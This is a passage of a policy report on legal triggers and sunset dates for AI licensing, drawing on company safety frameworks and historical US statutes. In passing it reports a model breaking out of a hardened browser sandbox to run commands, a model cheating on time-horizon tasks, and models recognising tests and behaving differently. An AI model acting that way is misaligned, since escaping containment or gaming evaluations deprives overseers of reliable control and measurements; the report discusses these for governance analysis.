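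The 90-day delay in the power-grid clause gives the agency time to hire licensing staff, but it also gives every developer a reason to release its models before it ends. OpenAI rated Astra at its Critical level for cyberattacks on 1 September 2026 and released it two days later. If that decision had started a 90-day delay, licensing would have begun on 30 November, 88 days after the release. A temporary hold on models with the same capability would close this gap, but it would also stop companies before the agency had any procedure for approving their models.

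The condition for ending licensing needs to differ from the one that started it. Later models usually keep the abilities of earlier ones, so if licensing ends only when no covered model exceeds 24 hours, it will probably never end. It might be better to end licensing once power companies have fixed the weaknesses that a model could attack, or once developers' safeguards have held up under testing. The licensing power could also expire after two years unless the Director makes a new finding. Without a deadline, a Director who likes the power could keep putting off a review. A Director who dislikes it could withdraw the finding in her first week, but this would be harder if withdrawal required the same evidence and published reasons as the original finding.

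OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. A law could similarly suspend licensing when a foreign model with the same capability is freely available, since holding back domestic models would then protect fewer people.

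### OpenAI's Critical designation

Company frameworks are the closest thing to a real test of capability triggers. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cyberattacks if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

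OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, but let other work on the model continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for models intended for release and said that the largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitored.

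The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. The company's evidence included the model breaking out of a hardened browser's protections and running commands on the computer. OpenAI justified the release by saying that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited access to the most advanced cyber functions.

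The threshold seems to have made a difference, since OpenAI accepted delays and costs that it could have avoided. But the Hugging Face breach happened first, and OpenAI described the two-week pause as a response to it, so the threshold doesn't fully explain the pause. Outsiders also can't easily judge whether OpenAI followed its own rule, because the rule required a halt only until OpenAI had specified safeguards that it considered adequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, had already called the equivalent standard for the High level "super vague". OpenAI was still working on the promised rewrite on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

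The wording of the required finding also affects when a statute applies. A statute triggered when a developer "cannot rule out" a capability would have applied to Astra on 7 August. If the trigger were instead the developer's determination that the model has the capability, the statute would have applied 25 days later, after the company had made most of its decisions about safeguards.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

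Anthropic began with a more automatic rule. Its September 2023 policy defined capability levels and the safeguards for each. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In May 2025, one of these levels led Anthropic to activate stronger protections, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, and it reports that the cost was reasonable.

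On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pledge. The news site Semafor called the old rule a "binary trigger" and described the new approach as more flexible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the total risk depends on all developers. It says that if one paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

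The company gave other reasons in its announcement. Models had come close to its thresholds, but its tests couldn't show whether the models had crossed them, which weakened the case for asking others to act. It had hoped governments would respond as models reached dangerous levels, but they mostly hadn't. It also thought it might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, because protecting a model from the most capable states would probably require help from national security agencies.

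Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances. If it has a clear lead with a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It makes a similar promise for the case where all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards. In both cases Anthropic itself judges whether the condition applies. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by 26 May, much faster than most legislatures could amend a law.

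Some of these reasons would not apply to a statute. A law binds every developer in the country, so a company that follows it doesn't fall behind domestic rivals, though it might still fall behind foreign ones. Anthropic says the best way to apply its recommendations is probably for outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers. But a law wouldn't make the tests any clearer, so an official would be just as unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold, and would have to defend her answer against a company with better access to the model.

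### Why Congress can make a law depend on a finding

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so a company might argue that Congress can't let an official decide when licensing begins. The Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments for more than two centuries. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), importers challenged a tariff law that let in sugar, coffee and some other goods free of duty. If the president found that a country exporting them charged "unreasonable" duties on American products, he had to suspend the exemption for that country, and duties listed in the law applied. The Court upheld the law because Congress had decided what would happen and the president only determined whether the triggering event had occurred. Two justices disagreed on this point because they thought the law gave him too much discretion.

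*J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928) allowed more discretion. A 1922 law required the president to adjust tariffs by up to half the existing rate to equalize production costs at home and abroad. The Court held that Congress may delegate such a decision if it provides an "intelligible principle" for the official to follow.

The Court confirmed this test by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned the charges that fund telephone and internet services for poor and rural customers. Congress had set no maximum for the charges. The majority said it was enough that the law made clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority. By this reasoning, a trigger doesn't need a number such as 24 hours to be constitutional. A private company also helped calculate the charges, which the Court accepted because the Federal Communications Commission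 kept the final decision. So a group like METR could measure a model's capabilities, as long as a government official made the finding.

A congressional committee can't make the finding, because under *INS v. Chadha* (1983) Congress can't let one of its chambers or committees change people's legal duties without passing a law. The head of the Government Accountability Office can't make it either under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), because Congress can remove him.

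The trigger in the power-grid clause would probably survive a court challenge. Even Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wants stricter limits on delegation and dissented in the 2025 case, accepted in *Gundy v. United States* (2019) that Congress can make a rule depend on facts found by the executive. The requirement that the Director approve each release is more vulnerable, because the clause gives her no standard for granting or refusing approval. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935), the Court struck down a power to ban certain oil shipments because Congress hadn't explained when the president should use it. A careful drafter would therefore write the licensing standards into the original law, even if they might never take effect.

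### How courts might review a disputed finding

Suppose the Director excludes attempts in which a model cheated and finds that its time horizon is 71 hours. This exceeds the statute's 24-hour threshold, so licensing begins. Northlight argues in court that the correct figure is 11.3 hours. If the statute counts cheating as failure, Northlight should win. If it doesn't mention cheating, the judges must first decide what "time horizon" means. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), they no longer defer to an agency's reading merely because a law is ambiguous. Congress can avoid much of this dispute by expressly letting the Director choose the scoring method.

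Northlight would have a harder time challenging the scientific finding. Courts normally ask only whether a finding is arbitrary or lacks a reasoned explanation. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Still, a Director who relied on the 71-hour figure alone would have to explain why she trusted a number that METR didn't consider robust. Her finding would be more likely to survive review if she had considered several tests and answered the main objections. Some of the evidence might be classified, which would make it harder for Northlight to challenge the finding and for the public to judge the result.

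This review also depends on which official the law chooses to make the finding. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the ordinary rules for challenging agencies don't apply to the president, so developers would have fewer grounds for attacking a presidential finding. Timing may matter more, because a lawsuit can easily last a year, and by then a frontier model may be out of date. Northlight may lose most of its sales if licensing applies during the case, even if it wins in the end. If the court suspends licensing, the company can release the model, and a later ruling for the government may come too late to matter.

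Someone might also sue because the Director refuses to make a finding. They would first have to show a concrete injury, which is difficult before a model has harmed anybody. Even then, under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), courts can usually order an agency only to take a specific step that the law requires. A law worded "if the Director finds" may not require any such step. If the law instead requires her to decide within 60 days, a judge can order her to do so, although she may still decide that the model isn't dangerous enough.

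## How automatic triggers have fared in other statutes

Congress wrote automatic triggers into law long before anyone proposed one for AI, and six of them have a useful record. Two depend on measurements, one of a bank's capital and the other of the ozone in a city's air. A third penalizes an agency's delay, and a fourth depends on an official's judgment. The last two were supposed to make politicians control the cost of Medicare, the federal health program mainly for people over 65. For each trigger, we examine who measured the condition, whether the trigger went off, whether the promised consequence followed, and whether anyone later weakened the clause.

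### Bank capital

A bank's capital, roughly what it owns minus what it owes, absorbs losses before the federal fund that insures deposits has to pay. In the 1980s, regulators often let weak banks keep operating in the hope that they would recover. GAO's *Bank Supervision*, a 1991 review of 72 cases, concluded that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of them. It recommended tripwires that would force regulators to act when a bank engaged in specific unsafe practices.

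Congress passed a tripwire law that year, but it tied the compulsory steps, known as prompt corrective action, to a bank's capital. For unsafe practices such as careless lending, it told regulators to write standards and left them more choice about enforcement. Under the ratios that applied in the 2008 crisis, a bank with $1 billion in assets and $35 million in capital was usually "undercapitalized", because its capital was 3.5 percent of its assets, below the 4 percent minimum. It had to submit a plan to rebuild its capital. If its capital fell to $20 million, or 2 percent, regulators generally had to close it within 90 days.

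GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) examined how the trigger worked during the financial crisis. From January 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell below the capital minimum, and 270 of them failed. At the end of the period, another 223 were still undercapitalized or on the official list of problem banks, and 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund. Only 30 were open, no longer undercapitalized and off the problem list. Another 25 banks failed without setting off the trigger.

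Regulators mostly did what the law required once a bank set off the trigger. The Federal Reserve's inspector general also concluded that they had applied the rules appropriately (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011). But the law's main purpose was to protect the insurance fund, and all 270 failures cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7 percent of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for banks that failed without setting off the trigger. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, the trigger seemed to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

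The trigger was late because capital is one of the last things to fall. Borrowers stop paying long before a bank has to record the full loss. At the end of 2007, bad loans equaled 3.2 percent of assets at banks that later failed, and 1.0 percent at healthy ones. Regulators usually noticed such signs. They had put more than 80 percent of the failed banks that GAO checked on a watch list, typically 631 days before the failure. Yet in many cases they took no enforcement action, or acted only days before the bank failed or fell below the capital threshold.

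These figures probably understate the value of the trigger, because they leave out banks that never came near it. Officials told GAO that many banks held extra capital to avoid reaching it. They also said the 90-day rule led to higher bids for failing banks, because buyers had time to inspect them, and helped state regulators resist pressure to keep those banks open. But some potential investors stayed away from weak banks because a forced closure would wipe out their investment.

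An earlier trigger would also cause more false alarms. GAO built a model that used earnings, bad loans and similar signs as well as capital. For early 2008, it estimated an average 20 percent chance of failure within a year for banks that later failed without setting off the trigger, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks. That is a useful warning, but if the estimate is right, four out of five banks with a 20 percent score will survive the year. A law could sensibly require an inspection on that evidence, but not a closure.

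The same weakness reappeared in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed. Both had strong capital measures in 2022, according to GAO. Silicon Valley Bank's assets had grown by 198 percent in two years, six times the typical growth of its peers. RegReport's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023) describes how the Federal Reserve began work on an enforcement action in August 2022 but hadn't finished it when the bank failed. In *Bank Supervision* (2024), GAO put the likely cost of the two failures at $22.5 billion and asked Congress to add triggers not based on capital. Congress had not acted by February 2026, 35 years after GAO first recommended tripwires for unsafe practices.

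Regulators and Congress have loosened some of the rules, mostly for healthier banks. A 2018 law lets small banks count as well capitalized if they pass a single test, according to the OCC (2026), which regulates national banks. In April 2026 regulators lowered that test from 9 to 8 percent and doubled the grace period, to a year, for banks that fall short (FDIC, *Agencies Finalize Changes to Community Bank Leverage Ratio*, 2026). For the largest banks' subsidiaries, another rule removed a 6 percent ratio from the definition of "well capitalized" and replaced it with a requirement of at most 4 percent (OCC, 2025). The new design should give an earlier warning and keeps the 3 percent minimum, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Banking Agencies Finalize the eSLR Rule, With Some Adjustments* (2025). None of these changes lowered the line at which regulators must close a bank.

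### Ozone deadlines

The Clean Air Act sorts areas with too much ozone into five classes, from Marginal to Extreme, each with a deadline for meeting the standard. If a Moderate area misses its deadline, it becomes Serious "by operation of law", with stricter duties and a later deadline. For example, strict permit rules then apply to factories that could emit 50 tons of certain pollutants a year, down from 100.

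The data usually come from three years of air monitor readings, and a state has little room to dispute them. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must still make a formal determination within six months of the deadline, and it's often late. EPA's *Final Determinations of Attainment by the Attainment Date* covers six Serious areas that were due to meet an ozone standard by 20 July 2021. EPA should have decided by January 2022 but didn't publish its decisions until that October. EPA (2025) found that the Shinnecock Indian Nation's land on Long Island had missed its deadline of August 2024. The area became Serious on 2 September 2025, about seven months after the decision was due.

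States can also volunteer for a higher class. Although the higher class is supposed to be a penalty, it comes with more time, so a state that expects to miss its deadline anyway may prefer to move early. Any trigger that both imposes stricter duties and extends a deadline can have this effect.

EPA has also reconsidered what an area must do after it is moved to a higher class. EPA's *State Implementation Plan Submittal Deadlines and Implementation Requirements for Reclassified Nonattainment Areas* (2025) set new deadlines for these areas and kept many requirements from the old class. An EPA fact sheet (2024) explains that states no longer had to show how they would meet a deadline they had already missed. In June 2026, EPA's *Ozone Reclassification State Implementation Plan Rule* (2026) proposed applying only the new class's requirements, for both past and future reclassifications.

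The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Proposes to Reduce Ozone-Mitigation Obligations for States Reclassified Due to Nonattainment* describes the old duties as "extinguished" under this proposal. If a state never submitted the controls on existing factories that it owed for a Moderate area, and the area then became Serious, the state would owe only the Serious version, which may be stricter but is due later. States would not have to write two overlapping plans, but a state that is late with its plans could also escape some duties because its air is still dirty.

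Other parts of the clause have been hard to weaken. EPA revoked its 1997 ozone standard in 2015, but areas that had not met it kept some of their duties. If they miss their old deadline, they must still put backup measures into effect, and those in the two worst classes must also charge large polluters fees. These duties rest on a section of the act that prevents "backsliding" when a standard changes, and EPA cites a 2018 appeals court ruling, *South Coast Air Quality Management District v. EPA*, in support of them.

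An area leaves the system by a different test from the one that brought it in. The state must show clean readings, show that the improvement comes from permanent cuts in pollution, and have a plan for keeping the air clean. Ozone forms in heat and sunlight, so the last two conditions stop an area from escaping its duties because of one cool summer. EPA approved an application that Ohio made in December 2025 for the seven counties around Cleveland to leave the system.

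### The hazardous-waste hammers

By 1984 many members of Congress thought that EPA was unable or unwilling to write all the rules that the hazardous-waste law required. *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984* (U.S. Congress, 1984) added hammer clauses to that law. EPA faced a series of deadlines for deciding how companies must treat different groups of waste before putting them in landfills or other land disposal sites. If it missed the deadline for a group, the law would generally ban that group from land disposal, even if companies had nowhere else to send it.

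Even a chemical company that disliked treatment standards had a reason to want them issued on time, because it could lose access to landfills without them. Porter (1986), the EPA official in charge of the program, counted 72 deadlines in the amendments, 58 of them within two and a half years. He wrote that the hammers were usually "more draconian" than the agency's normal requirements.

The table gives the five main deadlines for land disposal, with the dates of EPA's rules from the Federal Register. The "California list" was a group of mostly liquid wastes that California had already restricted.

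| Wastes | Deadline | If EPA set no standard | What EPA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Ban | Published a rule on 7 November |
| California list | 8 July 1987 | Ban at levels written into the law | Published a rule on 8 July |
| First third of remaining wastes | 8 August 1988 | Limits on landfill use | Issued a rule on time, but set no standards for some wastes |
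| Second third | 8 June 1989 | Limits on landfill use | Issued a rule on time, again with gaps |
| Final third, plus all the gaps | 8 May 1990 | Ban | Issued a rule on the last day |

EPA met all five deadlines, at least formally, partly by leaving the harder wastes for later. The law allowed this for the first two thirds of the wastes, where the penalty was milder. A company could still send a waste without a standard to a landfill if the landfill met certain technical requirements and the company certified that no practical treatment was available. These wastes did not face a complete ban until May 1990, and EPA then set standards for them.

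The deadlines also sometimes arrived before there was enough capacity to treat the waste. In that case, the law let EPA postpone a standard for up to two years, and the agency did so for some solvent wastes in 1986. Without this exception, the ban would have affected companies that were willing to comply but had no treatment plant to use.

In *Hazardous Waste Treatment Council* (1989), the D.C. Circuit told EPA to explain better why it had based the solvent standards on available technology after first proposing to consider health risks as well. The same court struck down parts of the final rule in 1992. Congress weakened the law in 1996 by exempting some wastes that companies dilute and send through water treatment systems or inject into deep wells. EPA may have written these rules less carefully because of the deadlines, but courts also reject rules that agencies took years to write.

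This is the best record of the six. It doesn't prove that the hammers worked, since Congress was also watching EPA closely in those years. But EPA was months late with its ozone decisions and, as the next case shows, more than four years late with a study that had no hammer.

### The mercury finding

In 1990 Congress required EPA to regulate toxic air pollution from most large industrial sources, but made an exception for power plants. EPA first had to study the danger to public health, and would then regulate the plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". Much of the concern was about mercury from burning coal. The study was due in November 1993, but the law set no deadline for the finding.

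EPA finished the study in February 1998. It made the finding in December 2000, a month before President Clinton left office. In 2005, under President Bush, EPA reversed the finding and removed power plants from the list of industries it had to regulate. An appeals court rejected the removal in *New Jersey v. EPA* (2008) because EPA could take an industry off the list only by showing that its emissions met specific safety conditions, which it hadn't tried to do. EPA confirmed the original finding in 2012, under President Obama, and issued the first national limits. Plants had to start complying in April 2015, more than 24 years after Congress passed the law.

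Two months later, in *Michigan v. EPA*, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that EPA had made the finding unlawfully. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's (2026) summary, an agency must consider costs when it decides whether regulation is "appropriate and necessary." EPA had planned to consider them only later, when it set the limits. It estimated that the limits would cost $9.6 billion a year. The direct benefits it could express in dollars, from cutting mercury and similar pollutants, were only $4 million to $6 million. Including the health benefits of the accompanying cuts in other pollution raised the total to between $37 billion and $90 billion.

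The limits stayed in force while EPA prepared a new finding, which it issued in 2016. By then most plants had installed the equipment. The agency reversed the finding in 2020 and restored it in 2023. EPA has changed direction four times since 2000, each time after the presidency changed parties.

Despite these reversals, the 2012 limits were still in place in December 2026. In February 2026 EPA repealed a stricter version from 2024, and EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) puts the savings at $670 million. The Harvard program explains that the repeal ended tighter limits for plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal, and left the 2012 standards in force. Because EPA repealed only the 2024 changes, the 2023 finding appears to remain in effect. Opponents have challenged the repeal in a court filing published by Earthjustice, an environmental law group.

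The president also got around the limits by exempting plants, which the act allows if the technology they need is unavailable and an exemption is in the interest of national security. Courthouse News reports that opponents sued over exemptions under this "never-before-used" clause. So an official who can't remove a requirement may still be able to excuse particular companies from it.

The finding's wording mattered because "appropriate" brings in costs and other policy questions, so each new administration could reach its own answer from largely the same science. A finding that a model can disable a power grid without human help is narrower, and a new Director would need different evidence or a different reading of the tests to reverse it. The limits lasted because, under the 2008 ruling, removing power plants from the list was harder than reversing the finding.

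### The Medicare funding warning

The 2003 Medicare law set up a trigger that requires politicians to respond. Medicare gets some of its money from payroll taxes and patients' premiums, and much of the rest from the general budget. Each year the program's trustees calculate whether the general budget will have to cover more than 45 percent of spending in the current year or any of the next six. If they find that it will in two consecutive annual reviews, they issue a funding warning. The president must then propose a bill, and Congress considers it, or an alternative, under a fast-track procedure.

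The measurement behind the Medicare trigger worked, and the trigger went off often. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2022) counts eleven warnings by April 2022, one in each year from 2007 to 2013 and from 2018 to 2021. The warnings led to one presidential proposal and no law.

President Bush made that proposal in February 2008. The House introduced it as a bill, then voted in July to switch off its fast-track procedure for the rest of the year. In January 2009 it switched the procedure off for another two years. It could do so by a simple majority because each chamber controls its own rules. The Senate's fast-track procedure guaranteed a way to get a bill out of committee, but opponents could still filibuster to prevent a final vote.

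Later presidents submitted nothing. Presidents of both parties have argued that the Constitution lets them decide which bills to recommend, so Congress can't order them to propose one. Bush said this when he signed the law in 2003, and the Obama administration treated the duty as advisory. The Congressional Research Service finds the argument unconvincing when the president can choose what the bill says. But courts have rarely interpreted that part of the Constitution, and the failure to submit proposals had no legal consequence.

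Supporters thought the warning would at least focus attention on the budget. A July 2008 paper, also called *Medicare Trigger*, pointed to a forecast that Medicare would grow to 17 percent of the economy by 2082, about six times its share in 2006. Critics disliked the measure itself. The Congressional Research Service's example, based on 2012 estimates, helps explain why:

- The program would spend $585 billion and receive $289.3 billion from its own taxes, premiums and similar sources. The general share is therefore 50.5 percent.
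- A tax or premium increase of $32.5 billion would reduce the share to 45 percent.
- Cutting hospital spending would take $59 billion to reach 45 percent, because a cut also reduces the total that the share is based on.
- Cutting spending on doctors and outpatient care would take $108.2 billion, because patients' premiums for that care would fall too.

Payroll taxes pay for most hospital care, so the $59 billion cut would get rid of the warning without saving the general budget anything. Marilyn Moon, a former trustee, said the standard makes "very little sense the more you look into it", according to *Senate Budget Process Legislation Embraces Misguided "45 Percent Trigger"* from CBPP, a think tank that generally favors social spending. CBPP also complained that the measure pushed Congress away from using general tax revenue to help Medicare, and it supported a House bill that would have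 repealed the trigger. Politicians might have found warnings based on a better measure harder to dismiss, but they could still have ignored them.

### The Independent Payment Advisory Board

The Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Obama's health insurance law, included a much stronger trigger. It created the Independent Payment Advisory Board, a panel of 15 experts, to cut Medicare spending when it grew too fast. Every year from 2013, the Medicare agency's chief actuary had to compare expected growth in spending per person with a target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)*. If growth exceeded the target, the board would propose savings, which would take effect unless Congress found the same savings another way.

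The trigger never went off. Medicare spending per person grew by only about 1.3 percent a year between 2010 and 2016, well below the target. Neither Obama nor Trump appointed anyone to the board, but that would not have stopped the cuts process, because the health secretary had to make the proposals if there was no board. Avalere's *Update on The Medicare Trustee’s Report* says that the trustees expected the process to start for the first time in 2021.

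Congress abolished the Independent Payment Advisory Board in a February 2018 budget law, without waiting to see how it would work. The House had voted 307 to 111 for repeal on 2 November 2017, according to the American Hospital Association's *House votes to repeal Independent Payment Advisory Board* (2017), so many Democrats must have joined the Republican majority. The next day, *FAQs* (2017) from the health policy group KFF noted that the board still had no members. Opponents had called the board a "death panel", although its task was to control what Medicare pays. HealthExec's *Budget deal delays DSH cuts, repeals ACA panel, changes MIPS cost component* quotes KFF's Larry Levitt, who saw the repeal as a sign that both parties have doubts about controlling health costs.

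A harsh default helps its supporters only if it survives, and here opponents had nearly eight years, spanning four congressional elections, to repeal it. They also had few reasons to compromise, since there was nothing yet to cut and repeal took nothing away from any patient. The Medicare warning was never repealed in the period the Congressional Research Service's account covers, probably in part because it was so easy to ignore.

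### Comparing the six cases

| Trigger | Who measured | Did it go off? | Did the consequence follow? | Was it later weakened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital (1991) | Banks reported figures and regulators classified them | Yes, for 569 banks in 2006–2010, mostly too late | Yes, but every failure after the trigger cost the insurance fund money | Somewhat, for healthier banks; the closure line stayed |
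| Ozone deadlines (1990) | Air monitors, then EPA | Yes, often months late | Yes, with stricter duties and more time | A 2026 proposal would cancel duties from the old class |
| Hazardous-waste hammers (1984) | The calendar | The full ban was mostly unnecessary because EPA issued rules; milder limits applied to some wastes | EPA met the five main deadlines, with gaps and postponements | Yes, Congress exempted some wastes in 1996 |
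| Mercury finding (1990) | EPA, after a late study | Yes, in 2000, with two later reversals | Yes, but limits applied only from 2015 | EPA repealed the 2024 limits; the 2012 limits remain |
| Medicare warning (2003) | Medicare's trustees | Yes, 11 times by April 2022 | One proposal and no law | The House switched off its procedure in 2008 and 2009 |
| Payment board (2010) | Medicare's chief actuary | No | No occasion arose | Congress repealed it in 2018 |

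The banking case depends on data that an AI agency won't have. Thousands of banks report similar figures every quarter, and GAO could test its warning signs on hundreds of failures. Choosing a threshold for AI is much harder because there are only a few dozen frontier models. But bank triggers are late because falling capital reflects losses that have already occurred. An AI trigger could act earlier, since a capability test may find a danger before anyone is hurt.

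Ozone is easier to measure than the abilities of an AI model, because a model may recognize a test and behave differently, while the air is the same whether or not a monitor is running. Delay would also matter more for AI. EPA missed its January 2022 deadline by nearly nine months. Ozone usually changes slowly from year to year, but a developer could release several new models during a delay that long.

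The hammers worked in a field where engineers already knew how to treat many wastes, for example by burning them. An AI agency might face a deadline for safety standards when nobody knows which safeguards are adequate. It could then write an empty rule to avoid the hammer, or let the ban take effect. Companies also can't easily send their landfill waste abroad, but customers who lose access to a domestic model may be able to use a foreign one.

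In the mercury case, early compliance was hard to undo because plants had already paid for their filters. Many AI safeguards are software or ongoing work such as monitoring, and a developer could drop them within days if a new official withdrew the finding. Frequent reversals would therefore weaken an AI rule more than they weakened the mercury limits.

The two Medicare cases should worry supporters of licensing most, but the politics of licensing are different. Cuts to Medicare threaten millions of patients and nearly every hospital, while licensing would apply first to a few large developers. Those developers have plenty of money for lobbying, but after a serious incident they might have less support in Congress than hospitals do. An AI trigger might also go off within a year or two of the law's passage, which would leave opponents much less time to repeal it than they had with the payment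 board.

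## How sunset dates have fared in other statutes

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often legislatures renew expiring laws, because people mostly remember the contested renewals. State agencies with end dates and federal programs with expired spending authority get less attention, but they are numerous enough to show how often renewal happens.

### State agencies with end dates

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976. The Colorado General Assembly's *The Sunset Process* explains the current rules. A state office reviews a regulatory agency before its end date, and the agency's regulation continues only if the legislature passes a bill. Otherwise, the agency has a year to wind up its work, during which legislators can reconsider, though advisory committees don't get this extra year.

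Thirty-six states had some kind of sunset law by 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. Members introduced more than 70 federal versions in the 94th Congress (1975–1976) alone, but Congress never passed a general one.

Most states kept their sunset laws on the books. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, classified the states using data from 2009. Five had repealed their sunset laws, Rhode Island's was inactive, three states held reviews only irregularly, and three had never had such a law. The other 38 had a regular process. Enthusiasm had faded by the 1990s, according to the Archbridge Institute, and research on whether the laws work has been mixed.

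Few agencies are abolished, even under an active sunset program. The Texas legislature has abolished a little over 40 agencies outright since 1977 and moved the work of about 50 more elsewhere, according to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission. That is less than one outright abolition a year in a state with roughly 130 agencies under review, and those abolished tended to be small. By the commission's own estimate, its reviews have produced about $1 billion in savings and extra revenue. Changes to the surviving agencies may matter more than the closures. *Legislative Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, a 1989 article, suggested that the Colorado legislature's separate review of agency rules may have had a greater effect inside the government than the end dates did.

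Politicians can also use an agency's end date as leverage to pass an unrelated bill. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, was due to expire along with several smaller boards. Hardly anyone wanted to stop licensing doctors, but Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick wanted a special session on a bill about which bathrooms transgender people could use, and the legislature adjourned without renewing the boards. The governor then had to call a special session, which renewed the boards but did not pass the bathroom bill.

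### Federal programs that outlive their authorization

Congress often uses one law to set up a program and authorize its spending until a certain year, and another to provide the money. If the authorization expires but Congress keeps providing money, the program usually continues. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2025) found 1,326 authorizations that had expired before fiscal year 2025. The office could link 457 of them to specific sums, which came to $500 billion. RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026) calls programs funded after their authorizations expire "zombie programs" and gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission as an example.

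The total changes little from year to year. The National Taxpayers Union's *Zombie programs and a 500 billion oversight failure* puts the 2024 figure at $516 billion for 491 expired authorizations. An expired authorization is a weak threat when so many programs keep their funding after one. These figures don't show what share of expiring programs survive, because the budget office lists only those that still receive money.

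An AI testing center could keep operating in the same way after its authorization ran out. An end date on its legal powers would be more serious, because if Congress let the testing program in S. 2938 expire, funding alone wouldn't restore the government's power to demand a model from Northlight.

There is no similar count of expired regulatory powers. The five laws below illustrate different outcomes, so they can suggest what helps a law get renewed, but not how likely renewal is.

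### Drug review fees

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and this requirement has no end date. Around 1990 the FDA had too few reviewers, and companies often waited more than two years for a decision. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that the FDA spends on reviews, and the FDA commits to deadlines for most decisions. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the median wait for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001.

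The power to collect the fees expires every five years. Congress has renewed it six times, most recently in September 2022, and it now runs until 30 September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its goals and fees with the industry and sends Congress the result. If the power lapsed, companies would still need approval but would wait longer for it, because the FDA would lose much of the money that pays its reviewers. In September 2007, days before the deadline, the FDA warned that it would soon have to send layoff notices to staff.

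The 2007 renewal also gave the FDA new powers. Three years earlier, Merck had withdrawn its painkiller Vioxx after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Until 2007 the FDA had little power to make a company study a drug already on sale, and had to negotiate over new label warnings. The renewal let it require safety studies after approval, order label changes, make companies follow plans for managing a drug's risks, and fine companies that didn't comply.

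The Vioxx scandal created the demand for stronger powers, but Congress passed no law granting them in the three years after the drug's withdrawal. The expiry date for the fees then gave supporters a renewal bill that had to pass by a known date. People who want AI licensing could reasonably hope for something similar after an incident. Their opponents can also use renewals, as the 2012 bill showed by creating a faster route for drugs that look like a major improvement.

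The fees also have a drawback that any AI version would share. They now fund well over half of the FDA's work on human drugs, and critics worry that the agency will be too eager to please the companies that pay them. In 2007 Congress responded by requiring the FDA to consult patient and consumer groups before each renewal.

### Foreign surveillance under section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was the standard example of a controversial law that Congress always renewed, until it expired on 12 June 2026. It let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from US phone and internet companies without a court order for each target. Americans' messages to those targets end up in the same databases, and most of the dispute is about the FBI searching for them without a warrant.

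The law's predecessor, the Protect America Act of 2007, was temporary and expired after about six months. Congress then enacted section 702 in 2008, again with an end date. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) observes that every renewal set a new end date, and that Congress generally used renewals to change the law.

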